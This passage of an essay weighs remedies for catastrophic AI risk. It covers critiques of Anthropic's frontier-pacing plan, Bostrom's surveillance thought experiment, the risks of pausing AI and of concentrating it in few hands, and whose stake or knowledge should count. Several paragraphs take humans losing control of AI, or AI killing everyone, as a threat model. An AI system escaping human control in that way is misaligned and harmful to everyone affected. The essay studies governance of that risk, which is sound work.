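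David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects to a different cost. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones cannot. For example, audits costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

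Sacks is right about fixed costs, but the requirements Lifland quotes are for frontier companies and frontier models, so a well-drafted law could spare most start-ups. VandeHei and Allen mention another answer, that small models are dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify. The two answers are hard to combine, because exempting small models would not address their risks and covering them would impose the costs Sacks describes.

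The people proposing a remedy may also profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company equally would help the leading company stay ahead.

Other critics think the plan requires far too little of the companies. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humans lose control after six more generations of models, the promise would delay that loss by 84 days. He would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but he thinks a company that may be about to kill everyone should stop.

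### Watching everyone

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom discusses a far more intrusive remedy. He asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from ordinary materials. Somebody would have used one, since among billions of people a few want mass destruction and no state can watch them all. He hypothesises that some future technology could be like that, and would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at policing individuals and one another. As an extreme illustration, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and alert officers if someone seemed to be building a weapon. Bostrom describes the dangers of such a system and does not recommend introducing it now.

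Cremer and Kemp want researchers to count response risk, the danger that a remedy does harm of its own. The atomic bomb is an example. Refugee scientists urged the United States to look into building one because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and everyone has lived with the danger of nuclear weapons since.

Response risk can divide people who agree on every probability and for whom extinction would be equally bad. Suppose that universal surveillance would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 2%, but would add a 4% chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks living under the dictatorship would be half as bad as dying should accept the surveillance, because she takes on the equivalent of a 2% risk of death to avoid a 3% risk. Someone from a minority that the dictator would probably kill should refuse it, because she takes on a 4% risk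 of death to avoid the same 3% risk.

Slowing AI would create risks of its own, and Bostrom's 2026 paper lists more than a dozen. A pause might drive development underground or into the military, where fewer outsiders could check it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a jump in progress when it ended. Governments might also build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep that apparatus afterward.

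A pause on AI development could restrict more people's freedom the longer it lasted. The most capable AI now needs large data centres, so inspectors could enforce a limit by watching those. If the pause lasted until people could run dangerous AI on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned a computer. The burden could gradually spread from a few companies to everybody, and fall most heavily on people whom the police already distrust.

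### Keeping it in few hands

Some people would rather leave the most capable AI with a few trustworthy owners. This already happens to some extent. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic has also disclosed that unreleased Claude models found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although it needs an impractical amount of computing power. Keeping such models inside the company protects outsiders from anyone who would misuse them, but outsiders then can't use the models themselves and have to trust the company to tell them what it has found.

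Whole countries can be left out. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China and, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supports three bills to help restrain China's progress. Such rules can also affect countries that nobody regards as a threat. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including Kenya, could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May before it took effect.

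The owners would also decide how much risk everyone else runs. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than is rational for humanity. If AI kills everyone, a selfish owner counts only the loss of his own life, but humanity also loses every later generation. An owner who expects fame or a fortune has another reason to take the risk.

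Concentrated control could also produce too much caution. Bostrom imagines a single body that decides when to launch and whose members are never very old or very sick. Each generation of members might do best by waiting a few decades, and the next generation would then have the same reason to wait. Meanwhile old and sick people would keep dying, and no member would share their interest in hurrying.

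### Having a stake and knowing more

Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps separate two reasons for listening to people. The surgeon knows how likely the patient is to die during the operation, but the patient decides whether to have it because it is her life, and she would keep that right even if she understood nothing about hearts. The comparison fails as a guide to political decisions about superintelligence, which would affect all eight billion people at once and leave nobody able to opt out.

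Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. On this principle, people who would wear the collars or miss the cures have a claim to be heard because of what they stand to lose, even if they know no more than anyone else. An unequal stake supports giving people a vote or a veto, but it is not epistemic privilege, so it does not support giving their estimate of extinction risk more weight. Conversely, we should trust the estimate of an expert who has nothing to lose, but we should not let her decide for everyone.

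People who bear the burden sometimes also know more, including how much they value their own lives. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. A healthy official who assumed that the very old have little to lose from a risky launch might make the same mistake.

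People subject to a remedy may know how it works in practice. In March 2020 Kenya imposed a night-time curfew to slow the spread of Covid-19. On its first day, police in Mombasa beat and tear-gassed people queuing for a ferry home, which did not help keep them apart. Human Rights Watch reported that police violence killed at least six people in the curfew's first ten days. People in poor districts already knew how the police used their ordinary powers, and could have warned the epidemiologists what would happen when the police got emergency powers. A government planning emergency powers for an AI crisis would need to hear from people like them.

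Surveillance shows both the value and the limit of this knowledge. For years after the September 2001 attacks, the New York Police Department secretly watched Muslim neighbourhoods. Muslim New Yorkers later said people had become wary of strangers and stopped discussing politics in mosques. They knew this far better than the police did, and it is relevant to safety because frightened people are less likely to report a threat. But they couldn't tell from their own experience whether the programme had uncovered any plots. That information came from a senior police officer, who testified in 2012 that the programme had not produced a single lead in his six years in charge.

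People's interests make their testimony about export restrictions harder to use. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, called the American controls on China a failure in 2025. He knows the market as well as anyone, but the controls cost his company billions of dollars. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Liang's statement is better evidence about whether the controls were working, because he had little to gain from telling Washington that they were.

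A defender of the universality argument can reply that all of this concerns the side effects of a remedy. Whether it would prevent extinction is a technical question, and people don't learn the answer by bearing the remedy's burdens. Anthropic, for instance, recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, but Lifland's model suggests that this postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A patient waiting for a cure or a shareholder waiting for a profit couldn't have worked that out from how the delay affected them.

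The reply is right about how much safety a given delay would add if everyone complied, but people may not comply. A 90-day wait achieves little if engineers can quietly use the new model anyway, and they know better than any regulator how easy that would be. Liang knew which chips his company could still get, and the people under curfew in Mombasa knew what the police would do to them. Each of them could help predict whether a remedy would work as intended, but not whether a remedy that did would be enough to stop a superintelligent AI.
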